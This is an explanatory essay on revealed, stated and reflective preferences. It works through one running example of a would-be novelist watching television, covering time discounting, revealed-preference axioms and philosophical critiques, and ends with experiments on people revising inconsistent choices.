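# Revealed and reflective preferences: what one act shows about caring for a long-term goal, and how to combine many observations

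## The question and the terms it needs

People often act against goals they say they care about. A dieter orders dessert, and a worker who means to save for retirement spends the whole salary. One tradition, strongest in economics, infers people's preferences from what they do. Another gives more weight to what they would endorse after thinking it over. The choice between the two matters when a decision depends on other people's preferences, as when an economist judges a savings policy or a website ranks what to show next.

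Suppose Nadia says she wants to write a novel but spends a free Tuesday evening watching television. This raises three separate questions, which people easily confuse when they argue about cases like hers.

One question is whether it is logically possible for Nadia to care about the novel and yet freely watch television when she could have been writing it. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare thought something close to this was impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), he argued that the function of a judgement about what one ought to do is to guide conduct, so if Nadia had sincerely accepted "I ought to write now" and been able to write, she would have written. Donald Davidson disagreed. He thought it "absolutely certain" that people sometimes do one thing intentionally while believing that an alternative is open to them and judging that alternative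 better, all things considered. He called such acts incontinent, and the older name for them is akrasia. But both men were discussing judgements about the act at hand, and caring about a novel is not obviously the same as judging that one ought to spend this particular Tuesday on it.

Even if Nadia's evening is compatible with her caring about her novel, it may still be some evidence that she doesn't, just as a cough is compatible with perfect health but is still some evidence of a cold. How far the evening should lower an observer's confidence that she cares depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such an evening if she cares divided by its probability if she does not. Bayesian updating uses this ratio to revise confidence. If people who care about their novels and people who don't both watch a lot of television on Tuesdays, one Tuesday should change the observer's confidence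 very little. "Actions speak louder than words" could mean that conduct is the most reliable evidence of what a person judges best, or it could mean Hare's stronger claim that the judgement follows from the conduct.

The disagreement may last. After a year, Nadia has watched television on most evenings, yet whenever she thinks it through she still wants to write the novel. An observer then knows her habits and her considered view about as well as anyone could, but has to decide what the two together show about her preferences. The blog post *conditional revealed preference* proposes that a claim about someone's actual values should also predict what they would do in substantially different situations, for instance with different information. By that test, it matters what Nadia would do if she learned that a publisher was waiting for the book.

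### What a preference is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Nadia prefers X to Y". By that standard, "Nadia wants to write a novel" is incomplete, because it gives only one side of the comparison. She presumably prefers a life in which she writes the novel to one in which she never does. On Tuesday, however, she chose between an evening of television and one of the several hundred evenings of writing that a novel might take. Her preference between the two lives does not by itself determine her preference between the two evenings.

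Which option a person prefers also depends on what they want it for. In the encyclopedia's example, the choice between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether the person means to make a fire or build a shelter. An observer who sees Nadia turn on the television does not yet know whether she wants entertainment or rest after a bad day.

A revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. Economists study revealed preferences in a formal theory of choice. A stated preference is what a person, when asked, says they prefer or would choose. A reflective preference is what a person endorses after informed, unhurried consideration. Some philosophers explain it through second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire.

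On Tuesday Nadia's revealed preference is for television and her stated preference is for the novel. Her reflective preference might match either one. Perhaps she talks about the novel at parties because it sounds good, and would be content to drop it after a quiet weekend thinking about the years of work it would take.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to states of mind. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a psychological reading of preference now seems to dominate, although philosophers still argue about what economists mean by the word. Nadia's case is puzzling only on the psychological reading, because if her preference were simply her choice, the choice could not be evidence of anything further about her preference.

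### Weighing later against now

Nadia would enjoy television tonight, while the rewards of the novel, if any, are years away, so any reading of her choice depends on how she weighs the future. To discount a consequence is to give it less weight because it comes later. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty about whether it will arrive, and "time preference" only for favouring immediate utility over delayed utility simply because it comes sooner. Nadia may give the finished novel little weight on Tuesday because she doubts that she will ever finish it, even if she cares whether she does.

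In the standard exponential model, a person gives a benefit d days away the weight δ^d, where δ is a number a little below 1, so each extra day of waiting removes the same proportion of the value. If the choice is between 100 dollars in d days and 110 dollars in d + 1 days, the values are 100 × δ^d and 110 × δ^(d+1). Dividing both by δ^d leaves 100 and 110 × δ, so the choice does not depend on d. A person who would wait the extra day a month from now would also wait it today, and economists call such preferences time-consistent. Samuelson, who introduced the model in 1937, thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people really behave this way.

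A time-consistent person can still be very impatient. Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, note that a lasting preference for having things now fits the exponential model, as long as the person applies it equally to every period. If Nadia discounted exponentially, she could still watch television every night, but on Monday she would already have planned to watch it on Tuesday, unless she learned something new in between.

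Hyperbolic discounting allows the plan and the act to come apart. Here the weight at a delay of d days is 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply value falls. The fall is steep over the first days and then flattens out. With k = 1, the example that Frederick and colleagues use to illustrate a reversal works out like this:

| Payment | Delay in days | Weight | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 0 | 1 | 100 |
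| 110 dollars | 1 | 1/2 | 55 |
| 100 dollars | 30 | 1/31 | 3.23 |
| 110 dollars | 31 | 1/32 | 3.44 |

The person takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, yet prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. They value the two payments equally when the smaller is nine days away and the larger is ten (100/10 and 110/11 are both 10). If their discounting stays the same as the month passes, they will prefer the larger payment until the smaller one is nine days away, and then change their mind.

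A k of 1 keeps the arithmetic easy but is far too steep for most people. In a 1981 experiment by Richard Thaler, which Frederick and colleagues describe, the median subject wanted 20 dollars in a month to give up 15 now, which implies a k of about 0.011. A person with that k would wait for the 110 dollars in both cases, but their preference would still reverse for smaller premiums. They would take 100 dollars now over 101 tomorrow (worth 99.89 now), but prefer 101 in 31 days (worth 75.12 now) to 100 in 30 days (worth 75.00 now).

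The evidence that real people behave this way is mixed. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 subjects switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both shrank. But *In search of the preference reversal zone* reports that exponential curves generally fitted its data better than hyperbolic ones, and that there was little evidence that either could predict when a reversal would happen. Most of these experiments also differ from Nadia's situation. Frederick and colleagues note that the studies they review found reversals among choices offered at a single time. To infer that the same person would switch as the days go by, we have to assume that their way of discounting does not change.

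Much of the later literature uses a simpler version, which Laibson named "quasi-hyperbolic" in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). The weights for the present and later periods are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The parameter δ represents ordinary patience. A β below 1 reduces the weight of every later period by the same factor. This extra weight on the present is called present bias.

Over a few days, δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Suppose an evening of writing takes away 6 units of Nadia's enjoyment that evening and brings her 7 units later, and her β is 0.75. On Monday, both the loss and the gain from writing on Tuesday are in the future, so she compares 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 with 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 and plans to write. On Tuesday, the loss is immediate and counts in full, so she compares 6 with 5.25 and turns on the television. The novel is worth 7 to her on both days, so on this model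 her Tuesday choice does not show that she has stopped valuing it or that she was lying on Monday.

That value of β is realistic. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.750 for rewards other than money, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.643 to 0.857. For money, they estimated 0.938 after correcting for selective reporting. The difference matters in the dollar example. With δ near 1, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow only if β is below about 0.91, so someone with the average β for money would wait. Present bias was weaker for effort than for real consumption, and Nadia's choice involves both.

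The arithmetic does not determine whether we should respect Monday's ranking or Tuesday's. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), favour what they call the long-run perspective, which is how a fully informed person would now want to behave in the future. They formalise it by imagining a period before any decision falls due, from which the person weighs all later periods equally. They concede that comparing welfare across a person's disagreeing selves is "in principle problematic". Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, argues that no measurement of utility can compare the short-term and long-term preferences, so economists have to choose between them on normative grounds. Monday's ranking is the natural choice if Tuesday's lapse was a mistake, but Frederick and colleagues observe that people who depart from the exponential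 model do not necessarily violate any principle they think they should uphold.

Broken plans can also be explained without present bias. In Newall and Peacey's model, people discount the future rationally, but only as far ahead as they have mentally simulated it, and ignore everything beyond that. On Tuesday, Nadia might not have pictured far enough ahead to include the finished novel. The model is theoretical so far, but it suggests that deliberately thinking further ahead might help her, whereas if she is present-biased, she needs some way of binding herself to her plan.

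### Naive and sophisticated agents

A present-biased person may or may not foresee the reversal. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they believe that their future selves will share their current preferences, and sophisticated if they know exactly how those preferences will change. If Nadia is naive and we ask her on Monday about the coming week, she will sincerely say that she is going to write every evening. If she is sophisticated, she also wants to write every evening but expects to watch television instead, so she might lend the set to her sister until the weekend. A naive Nadia would see no reason to do that, because she thinks her future self will want to write anyway.

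Foresight can change behaviour as well as forecasts. Suppose Nadia has promised her writing group a chapter by Saturday and needs one evening from Tuesday to Friday to write it. The programmes she would miss get better as the week goes on, so she gives up 3 units of enjoyment if she writes on Tuesday, 5 on Wednesday, 8 on Thursday and 13 on Friday. The chapter is worth the same whenever she writes it. β is now one half. The figures come from O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of someone who must miss a film on one of four Saturdays to write a report.

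Without present bias, Nadia would write on Tuesday, when she gives up least. If she is naive, she compares 3 now with half of 5 tomorrow, which is 2.5, and puts it off, expecting to write on Wednesday. On Wednesday she compares 5 with half of 8 and puts it off again. On Thursday she compares 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, so she waits until Friday and misses the best programme of the week. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would put it off on Thursday, so on Wednesday she compares writing that day with writing on Friday. She writes on Wednesday because 5 is less than 6.5. On Tuesday she knows she will do this, so she watches television that night, because 2.5 tomorrow is less than 3 now.

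The naive and the sophisticated Nadia both watch television on Tuesday, so an observer who sees only that evening cannot tell which she is. The observer would also need to see what she does on Wednesday, or ask her on Tuesday what she expects to do next. The novel is harder for a naive person than the chapter because it has no Friday deadline, so she can go on believing indefinitely that she will start tomorrow.

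O'Donoghue and Rabin thought that real people have elements of both types. Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, measured the mixture in an online experiment with a tedious task. She estimated participants' actual β at 0.82. Participants' beliefs implied a β of 0.87 for other people, close to the actual value, and 1.03 for themselves, which means no present bias. If Nadia resembles them, her Monday promise of a week's writing is sincere, but her friends are better placed than she is to predict how the week will go.

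## Revealed preference and what one choice shows

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, so that economics would no longer rely on something nobody could measure. Earlier economists largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and took a person to prefer X to Y when X would bring more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that no one could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen developed this idea in 1934, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rankings they worked with were still mental evaluations. Samuelson wanted to "start anew" and drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

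Economists already used assumptions about preferences to derive predictions about demand, meaning how people's purchases change with prices and income. Samuelson hoped to derive the same predictions from restrictions on the purchases themselves, which anyone can observe. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), he derived only some of them, and Houthakker obtained the rest in 1950 by adding further restrictions. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. The programme had begun as an attempt to get rid of utility but led to a method for calculating it, although "utility" now meant only a set of numbers that reproduces a person's ranking.

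### The axioms

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears. On Monday apples cost 2 dollars a kilo and pears 1 dollar, and the shopper buys 4 kilos of each. On Thursday apples cost 1 dollar and pears 2, and the shopper buys 2 kilos of apples and 5 of pears. These prices and quantities come from an example in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024).

| | Cost at Monday's prices | Cost at Thursday's prices |
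|---|---|---|
| Monday's basket (4 kilos of apples, 4 of pears) | 12 dollars | 12 dollars |
| Thursday's basket (2 kilos of apples, 5 of pears) | 9 dollars | 12 dollars |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Thursday's basket and kept 3 dollars in change, but bought Monday's basket instead. On Thursday both baskets cost 12 dollars, and the shopper bought the one they had passed over on Monday.

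The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out this pattern. It says that if you buy one basket when you could have afforded a different one, you never buy the second when you could have afforded the first. Here q^t is the basket someone buys on occasion t, p^t is the list of prices on that occasion, and p^t·q is what a basket q costs at those prices. If p^t·q^t ≥ p^t·q^s, the person could have afforded basket s when they bought basket t, and economists write q^t R q^s. The weak axiom requires that if q^t R q^s and the two baskets differ, then q^s R q^t does not hold.

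The weak axiom compares choices two at a time, so it can miss a longer circle, in which someone takes A when B is affordable, B when C is affordable, and C when A is affordable. The generalised axiom covers circles of any length. Write q^t P q^s if basket s was strictly cheaper than basket t when the person bought t. The axiom says that if q^1 R q^2 R … R q^K, then q^K P q^1 must not hold. Unlike the weak axiom, it allows a shopper who is indifferent between two equally expensive baskets to buy one today and the other tomorrow. The apple and pear purchases violate both axioms, because Thursday's basket was strictly cheaper on Monday and Monday's basket was affordable on Thursday.

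Afriat's theorem connects the generalised axiom to utility. A finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if there is a continuous utility function, rising with the quantities of the goods, that gives each purchased basket at least as much utility as every basket that cost no more at the time. To find out whether one exists, we look for a number u_t and a positive weight λ_t for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases

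u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (p^t·q^s − p^t·q^t).

The term in brackets is how much more basket s would have cost than basket t at the prices the person faced when buying t. For the shopper, Monday's prices give u_Thursday ≤ u_Monday − 3λ_Monday, and Thursday's prices give u_Monday ≤ u_Thursday. Together these imply u_Thursday ≤ u_Thursday − 3λ_Monday, which is impossible because λ_Monday is positive, so no utility function fits.

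A very small difference in what someone buys can change the result. If the shopper had bought 3.99 kilos of apples and 4.02 of pears on Monday, the basket would still have cost 12 dollars, but at Thursday's prices it would have cost 12.03, just more than the shopper spent. The two purchases would then satisfy both axioms. Chen and colleagues report that real and experimental data often fail the exact test. Economists have therefore devised measures of how badly someone fails, such as the share of the budget the person misspent, and rules for what to conclude from inconsistent choices.

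### What a single choice can show

These tests apply to sets of choices, and one choice alone cannot fail them. A basket is never strictly cheaper than itself, so a single purchase cannot form a circle. We can also explain any single purchase with a utility function that sets each basket's utility equal to its cost at that day's prices. The basket the shopper bought then has at least as much utility as any basket that cost no more. It would be strange to value fruit by its price on Monday, but Monday's purchase alone cannot rule that out.

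The same holds where there are no prices. An observer can infer one inequality from Nadia's choice on Tuesday, u(television on Tuesday) ≥ u(writing on Tuesday). It means that, at that moment and in those circumstances, she ranked television at least as high as the other things she believed she could do. The inequality is weak because she may have been indifferent.

The inequality does not include a finished novel, because that was not one of Nadia's options on Tuesday. Watching television did not mean giving up the novel either, since she could write on Wednesday and finish a day later. To infer that she prefers television to having written a novel, an observer would need to assume something about how one evening's writing affects the book and how much she values it.

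If she does write on Wednesday, she has violated the weak axiom only if an evening of television and an evening of writing are the same options on both days. They may not be, for example if she had a headache on Tuesday. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, illustrate the general point with someone who picks blueberries over huckleberries. The textbook prediction is that this person will pick blueberries again in a similar situation, but the choice leaves completely open which situations count as similar. The textbook advice to anyone choosing on the person's behalf is also to pick blueberries. That advice assumes the person ranks the berries the same way whether or not they make the choice themselves, which Köszegi and Rabin think is often unreasonable.

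### The closed cafe

On Saturday Nadia walks twenty minutes in the rain to a cafe where she likes to write, thinking it is open, and finds it closed. If we looked only at what she did and which options she actually had, we would wrongly conclude that she preferred a wet walk to a closed cafe over a dry morning at home.

A false belief can also hide an option. Suppose a friend had wrongly told her that her favourite cafe was closed, so she walked past it to one she liked less. An observer who knew that both were open would conclude that she preferred the second. Beck discusses a similar case, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would predict her next meal badly.

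Even without a mistake, how much a choice shows depends on what the person believes. Suppose staying at home has value 0 for Nadia, a morning's writing in the cafe has value v, and a wasted walk has value −c. If she thinks the cafe is open with probability p and goes by expected value, she sets out when p × v is at least (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when v/c ≥ (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.9, her walk shows only that v is at least one ninth of c. If p is 0.2, the same walk shows that v is at least four times c. An observer who does not know p therefore cannot tell from the walk whether she likes writing in the cafe a little or a lot.

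The same reasoning applies to Nadia's Tuesday evening. Leaving discounting aside, suppose she thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that this evening will decide whether her book ever gets written. If she goes by expected value and still watches television, the book can be worth at most a hundred times what she would give up by writing that evening. If she thinks the chance is one in ten thousand, the limit rises to ten thousand times what she would give up, so she could still value the book enormously. An observer can therefore infer from a single evening an upper limit on how much she values the book, but only if they know how much difference she thinks the evening makes.

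Köszegi and Rabin suggest that observers can sometimes use bets to find out what people believe. In their example, a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row, and a person may bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads wins a dollar with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins a dollar with probability 0.45. Someone who simply wants the dollar, and doesn't favor either side of the coin, will bet on tails only if they think tails is more likely. This belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads is the gambler's fallacy.

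An observer who knows about the fallacy can use it to interpret other choices. Suppose that after six heads the same person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails they ask for the reverse. Both times they ask for blueberries on the outcome they think more likely, so they evidently like blueberries better. An observer who instead attributed the bets to a taste for betting on changes in coin flips couldn't tell from the fruit requests which berry the person prefers.

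Nadia's friends could offer her a small bet on whether the cafe was open. They could also pay her for correctly predicting whether she would write on Wednesday, as long as the payment was too small to change what she did. Either way, they would be assuming a preference, that she would rather have the money than not, to learn her beliefs.

### Whether preference can just be choice

If an observer needs to know someone's beliefs to infer a preference from a choice, it is hard to see how the preference could simply be the choice. If the two were identical, knowing what Nadia did on Saturday would be enough to know what she preferred. Beck calls this the argument from belief and attributes it to the philosophers Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concluded that economists should abandon revealed preference. He thought its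 defenders rightly wanted economics to be testable, but misread this as a demand to avoid all mention of subjective states.

Hausman thought the mistake was especially clear when people tried to apply the theory to games. A chess player choosing a move has to compare the positions that could follow, but the opponent's reply will determine which one occurs. The player therefore has preferences among positions without getting to choose between them. Nadia's novel is partly like this. A publisher decides whether to accept it, so if her preferences were only her actual choices, she could not prefer acceptance to rejection.

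Philosophers raise another objection, which Beck calls the argument from causality. Economists often explain people's choices by their preferences. But if "Nadia preferred television" means only that she chose it, the statement cannot explain why she chose it, because an event cannot cause itself.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected on different grounds. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that we can't tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Suppose Nadia takes a slice of cake when two are left, but takes nothing when only one is left. These choices violate the weak axiom. But if she thinks it rude to take the last slice, her choices are consistent, which we could not learn from the choices alone.

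According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Sen also argued that talk of "revealing" a preference presupposes an inner state for the behaviour to reveal. Whether the behaviour does reveal that state is then an empirical question, and people sometimes act to conceal what they want.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that observers need to know about beliefs, but argues that this is a small concession. Beliefs come in only when the observer describes the options. Nadia did not choose a walk to a locked door. She chose a walk to a cafe that she believed was open, and a defender of revealed preference can still hold that preferring this to staying at home consists in choosing it, or in being such that she would. Beck quotes the two conditions that Thoma sets for describing options:

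- The description must be consistent with what the person believes about the nature and consequences of the actions open to them.
- It must include any feature of the situation, as the person perceives it, that would change their choice if they believed it to be absent instead of present, or the reverse.

These conditions also take care of the cake, because "the last slice" and "one of two slices" become different options.

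Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives two reasons to keep the choice-based reading of preference. The first is that people choose in many different ways, from habit or impulse in some cases and from long deliberation or a sense of obligation in others, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. An economist who makes no assumptions about the mental causes of choice can use the same theory for every case, and researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons. The second reason is that the options in decision theory have to be very detailed, for example coffee on a morning when there is no important meeting. People often drink coffee without forming any attitude towards an option described like that, so it is doubtful that a preference between such options is a state of mind.

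Beck thinks economists can keep the black box and still appeal to mental states. A functionalist, who identifies a mental state by its causal role, does not need to know which mechanism fills that role in a person or a pigeon. Beck also objects to Thoma's condition about features that would change the choice. If a feature would change Nadia's choice, the obvious reason is that she cares about it. An observer who uses such features to describe her options is therefore using information about her motives, even if the observer avoids the word "preference".

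Thoma could answer that the observer only has to notice when choices change, and needs no theory of why. That seems fair if the observer has watched many choices in varied conditions. But nobody could tell from one Tuesday whether Nadia's choice was affected by her tiredness, by a favourite series ending, or by nobody having asked to see a chapter. The two camps differ less over how to read a single act than their language suggests, because both need to know what she believed about her options and what else would have changed her mind, and her one choice doesn't reveal either.

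### Predicting choices in other circumstances

The blog post on conditional revealed preference tests Nadia's preferences by asking what she would have done if she had known something different or expected something different of other people. A reader commented that "real preferences" are one working part of a larger model of humans, so anyone who wants to infer them should also make sure that the larger model is good.

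To show what this adds, Beck adapts an example from Thoma in which someone drinks coffee on ordinary mornings but switches to tea before an important meeting to stay calm. If we watch only on ordinary mornings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice we have seen. But it is wrong about what produces those choices, so it will wrongly predict coffee on the day of the next important meeting.

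Several explanations of Nadia's Tuesday likewise agree about Tuesday and disagree about other days:

| Explanation | An ordinary Tuesday | A publisher asks to see the book | Her writing group turns out to be kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has no interest in the novel | Television | Television | Television |
| She wants to publish it, but expects that no publisher would read it | Television | Writing | Television |
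| She wants to write it, but dreads what the group will say | Television | Television | Writing |

Every row of the table gives the same ranking of her options on an ordinary Tuesday, so an observer who looks only at that ranking can't tell the rows apart. Asking what she would do in the other columns can distinguish them, at least in principle, and part of that test will actually happen if a publisher writes to her one day.

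Real cases are messier than the table. Someone with no interest in novels might still write one for a large enough advance, so the publisher's letter changes what Nadia stands to gain as well as what she knows. The letter might also make her want something she had not wanted before. Most of the other situations never arise. Friends can ask Nadia what she would do in them, but her answer is a forecast, and people with present bias tend to be too optimistic about themselves.

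The post does not say how different the other situations should be. Its author rejects one extreme, coherent extrapolated volition, which roughly asks what people would want if they knew much more and thought more clearly. The author objects that nobody can compute the answer, and that it would not predict what real people do when they learn a little more and are still as limited as before. The alternative is to ask about more realistic changes, which takes a model of the person that handles such changes well. The reader who commented on the post thinks a good model should predict accurately, make talk of preferences worthwhile, and perhaps stay fairly close to our intuitions about people, but suggests no way to measure the last two. Two observers could agree on everything Nadia has ever done and still attribute different values to her.

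Some facts about a person's preferences cannot be learned from their choices, even by an observer who could offer them any choice. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a person who always chooses cake over a painful death, but who would be happier having the death imposed on them than having the cake imposed. This is absurd, yet no choice the person makes could refute it, because the supposed preference is about outcomes they don't choose. In the same way, Nadia might be delighted if her television broke but miserable if she had given it away. Asking her to decide whether it should break would not test this, since the outcome would then be her choice. Köszegi and Rabin conclude that even standard economics rests on some assumptions that no one can check by observing behaviour, and they regard many of these as very reasonable.

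## Reflective preference and how it is found out

If we cannot tell from Nadia's choices what she prefers, we can ask her and give her time to think. Suppose she spends a weekend rereading her chapters, working out how many evenings the rest would take, and remembering what the last year of writing felt like. She then comes to a view about whether she would rather finish the novel or give it up. That view is her reflective preference. She has one even if she never spends that weekend, as long as there is some view she would have reached, much as a sugar cube is soluble before anyone puts it in tea.

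A person reflectively prefers X to Y if they would rank X above Y after considering both without hurry, with the information they could get and understand, and would stand by that ranking once they saw what it committed them to. This definition leaves open how much time or information is enough. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, aim for the preferences a person would hold after full deliberation and without any cognitive error. Nobody deliberates like that, so they assume that conditions closer to the ideal bring out preferences closer to the ones they are after. They admit that this assumption could fail. For instance, a person who makes two mistakes that cancel out may choose worse after correcting only one.

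### Neighbouring ideas

Nadia's stated preference can differ from her reflective preference because she hasn't thought about the choice, or because she has and is concealing her conclusion. If her parents pay her rent, she may tell them she would rather train as a lawyer, even though she has favoured the novel whenever she has thought about it.

Second-order desires are harder to distinguish from reflective preferences, since both involve stepping back from what one wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made them central to his account of free will in 1971. His best-known example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants his desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt also described a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what the craving feels like. The doctor wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, and on reflection would prefer not to.

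Richard Jeffrey made a similar point in 1974. A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and yet prefer to have the opposite preference. The two rankings are consistent because one is of actions and the other is of states of mind. Nadia might wish she preferred tax law to fiction because her life would be easier, without ever concluding that tax law was the better choice for her as she is.

Other philosophers ask what a person would want if they had full information. In Peter Railton's 1986 example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him worse, so he could reflect at length on what he does know and still prefer the milk. A version of Lonnie who knew everything relevant would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Railton asks what the informed self would want for the actual person, which can differ from what it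 would want for itself. A Nadia who already knew every sentence of her finished novel might have no wish to write it, but she could still want the actual Nadia to write it.

The economist's latent preference is the ranking a person supposedly has underneath their errors. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, describes it as the preferences people would act on if they were perfectly rational. These can differ from the preferences they would have with full information, because a perfectly rational person can still be unlucky. If the forecast gives a 2 per cent chance of rain, Nadia may reasonably leave her umbrella at home, but on the one day in fifty when it pours, a fully informed Nadia would want her to take it.

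Latent and reflective preferences differ when someone looks at an apparent error in their choices and decides to keep it. In one part of their study, Benjamin and colleagues fit a standard model of attitudes to risk to their participants' choices and treat every departure from the model as random error. Some of those participants had compared two of their own choices and said that the situations were different enough to justify choosing differently. The model treats this considered preference as random error too.

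Reflection can also settle what Nadia prefers but leave unclear in what sense she prefers it. Fanciullo discusses Jill, who would love wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. In his terms, she has a genuine preference for the wine, which reflects only what attracts or repels her, and a behavioural preference for the water, which reflects everything that moves her to act, including the promise. He links behavioural preference to choice and genuine preference to welfare. If Nadia decides after her weekend to carry on with the novel, we would still want to know whether the book attracts her or she feels she owes it to her writing group.

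### Urges and goals

Much of what competes with the novel on a Tuesday is momentary, and people can often tell an urge from a goal without long reflection. Someone on a diet might badly want the cookie in front of them. But if you took the cookie away and offered them a button that would send one from the shop straight to their stomach, they would probably not want to press it. They would happily press a button that removed their urge to eat cookies. And if you distracted them until they forgot about the cookie, they would not feel cheated when they remembered it later.

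Suppose Timmy wants to be an astronaut when he grows up. He would press a button that made him one. He would avoid any button that removed the wish, because without it he would never become an astronaut. If you distracted him until he missed the application deadline, he would be furious. Timmy's wish is for an outcome, so it persists when his surroundings change, whereas the dieter's urge depends on the cookie being there.

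The three answers do not always agree. Heroin addicts think up new ways of getting the drug and would presumably press a button that delivered it, but many would also press the one that ended the craving and consider the problem solved. Some people who hate their procrastination avoid reading about cures because they fear the cures might work. They are protecting a desire they do not endorse. The answers can also depend on when the person is asked. Nadia might gladly lose her taste for television while she is behind on a chapter, and want it back once the chapter is finished. The buttons are a reasonable way to find out whether a desire aims at an outcome, but the addict's case shows that a desire can do so without the person's approval.

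It is also hard to decide what the first button should deliver. Suppose it produced a finished novel with Nadia's name on it, and she refused to press it. She might not care about the novel, or she might want to write it herself. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, uses a similar question for nearly the opposite purpose. To separate what people pay attention to as a means from what they regard as part of a good life, he suggests asking whether they would let a clone do it for them. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing, and would be glad to hand the job over. Someone who has decided to be more honest with friends would not want a clone to have the honest conversations. Nadia wants the book if she would let the clone write it, but if she would rather write it herself, she values the work as well, and her refusal to press Timmy's kind of button is evidence that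 she cares.

Edelman also shows how such interviews can overturn the obvious reading of a choice. In his example, Janet takes a job she hates because she sees no other way to feed her children, and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. To find out whether the choice expresses that value, Edelman would ask what else she considered. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she should have found a wide variety, whereas a desperate search for any job would have produced a narrower list. In the second case, he thinks she prefers a better situation, and we learn little about her values from the job. Edelman says that his signs of a value almost always coincide in his experience, but he gives no data, and he concedes that the method favours people who are introspective and articulate.

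### Showing people their own inconsistencies

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, discovered that his choices between gambles violated one of his own axioms. He thought it over and changed his choices. In 1954 he wrote that preferences are subjective and in one sense cannot be wrong, but that in changing his he had "corrected an error". Experimenters have since tried to find out how many other people would react as he did.

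Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran their main experiment with 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first described rules for choosing between lotteries. One rule was that if you would pick an option from a set of three, you should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, and their decision could affect how much they earned. Subjects accepted the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time and the opposite of those rules only about 10 per cent of the time, so they were not just agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered.

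The subjects then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had found likely to make people break the rules. In one example, a subject can choose a 20 per cent chance of 10 dollars, a 40 per cent chance of 6 dollars or a 20 per cent chance of 7 dollars, and takes the chance of 10 dollars. When the 7-dollar lottery is removed, the same subject takes the chance of 6 dollars. The 7-dollar lottery is plainly worse than the 10-dollar one, so its presence may have made the 10-dollar one look better. Accepting a rule did not help people follow it. Subjects who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not accepted it, a difference small enough to be chance.

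At the end, subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing an option you passed over changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Choose the same way every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
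| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Swapping a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

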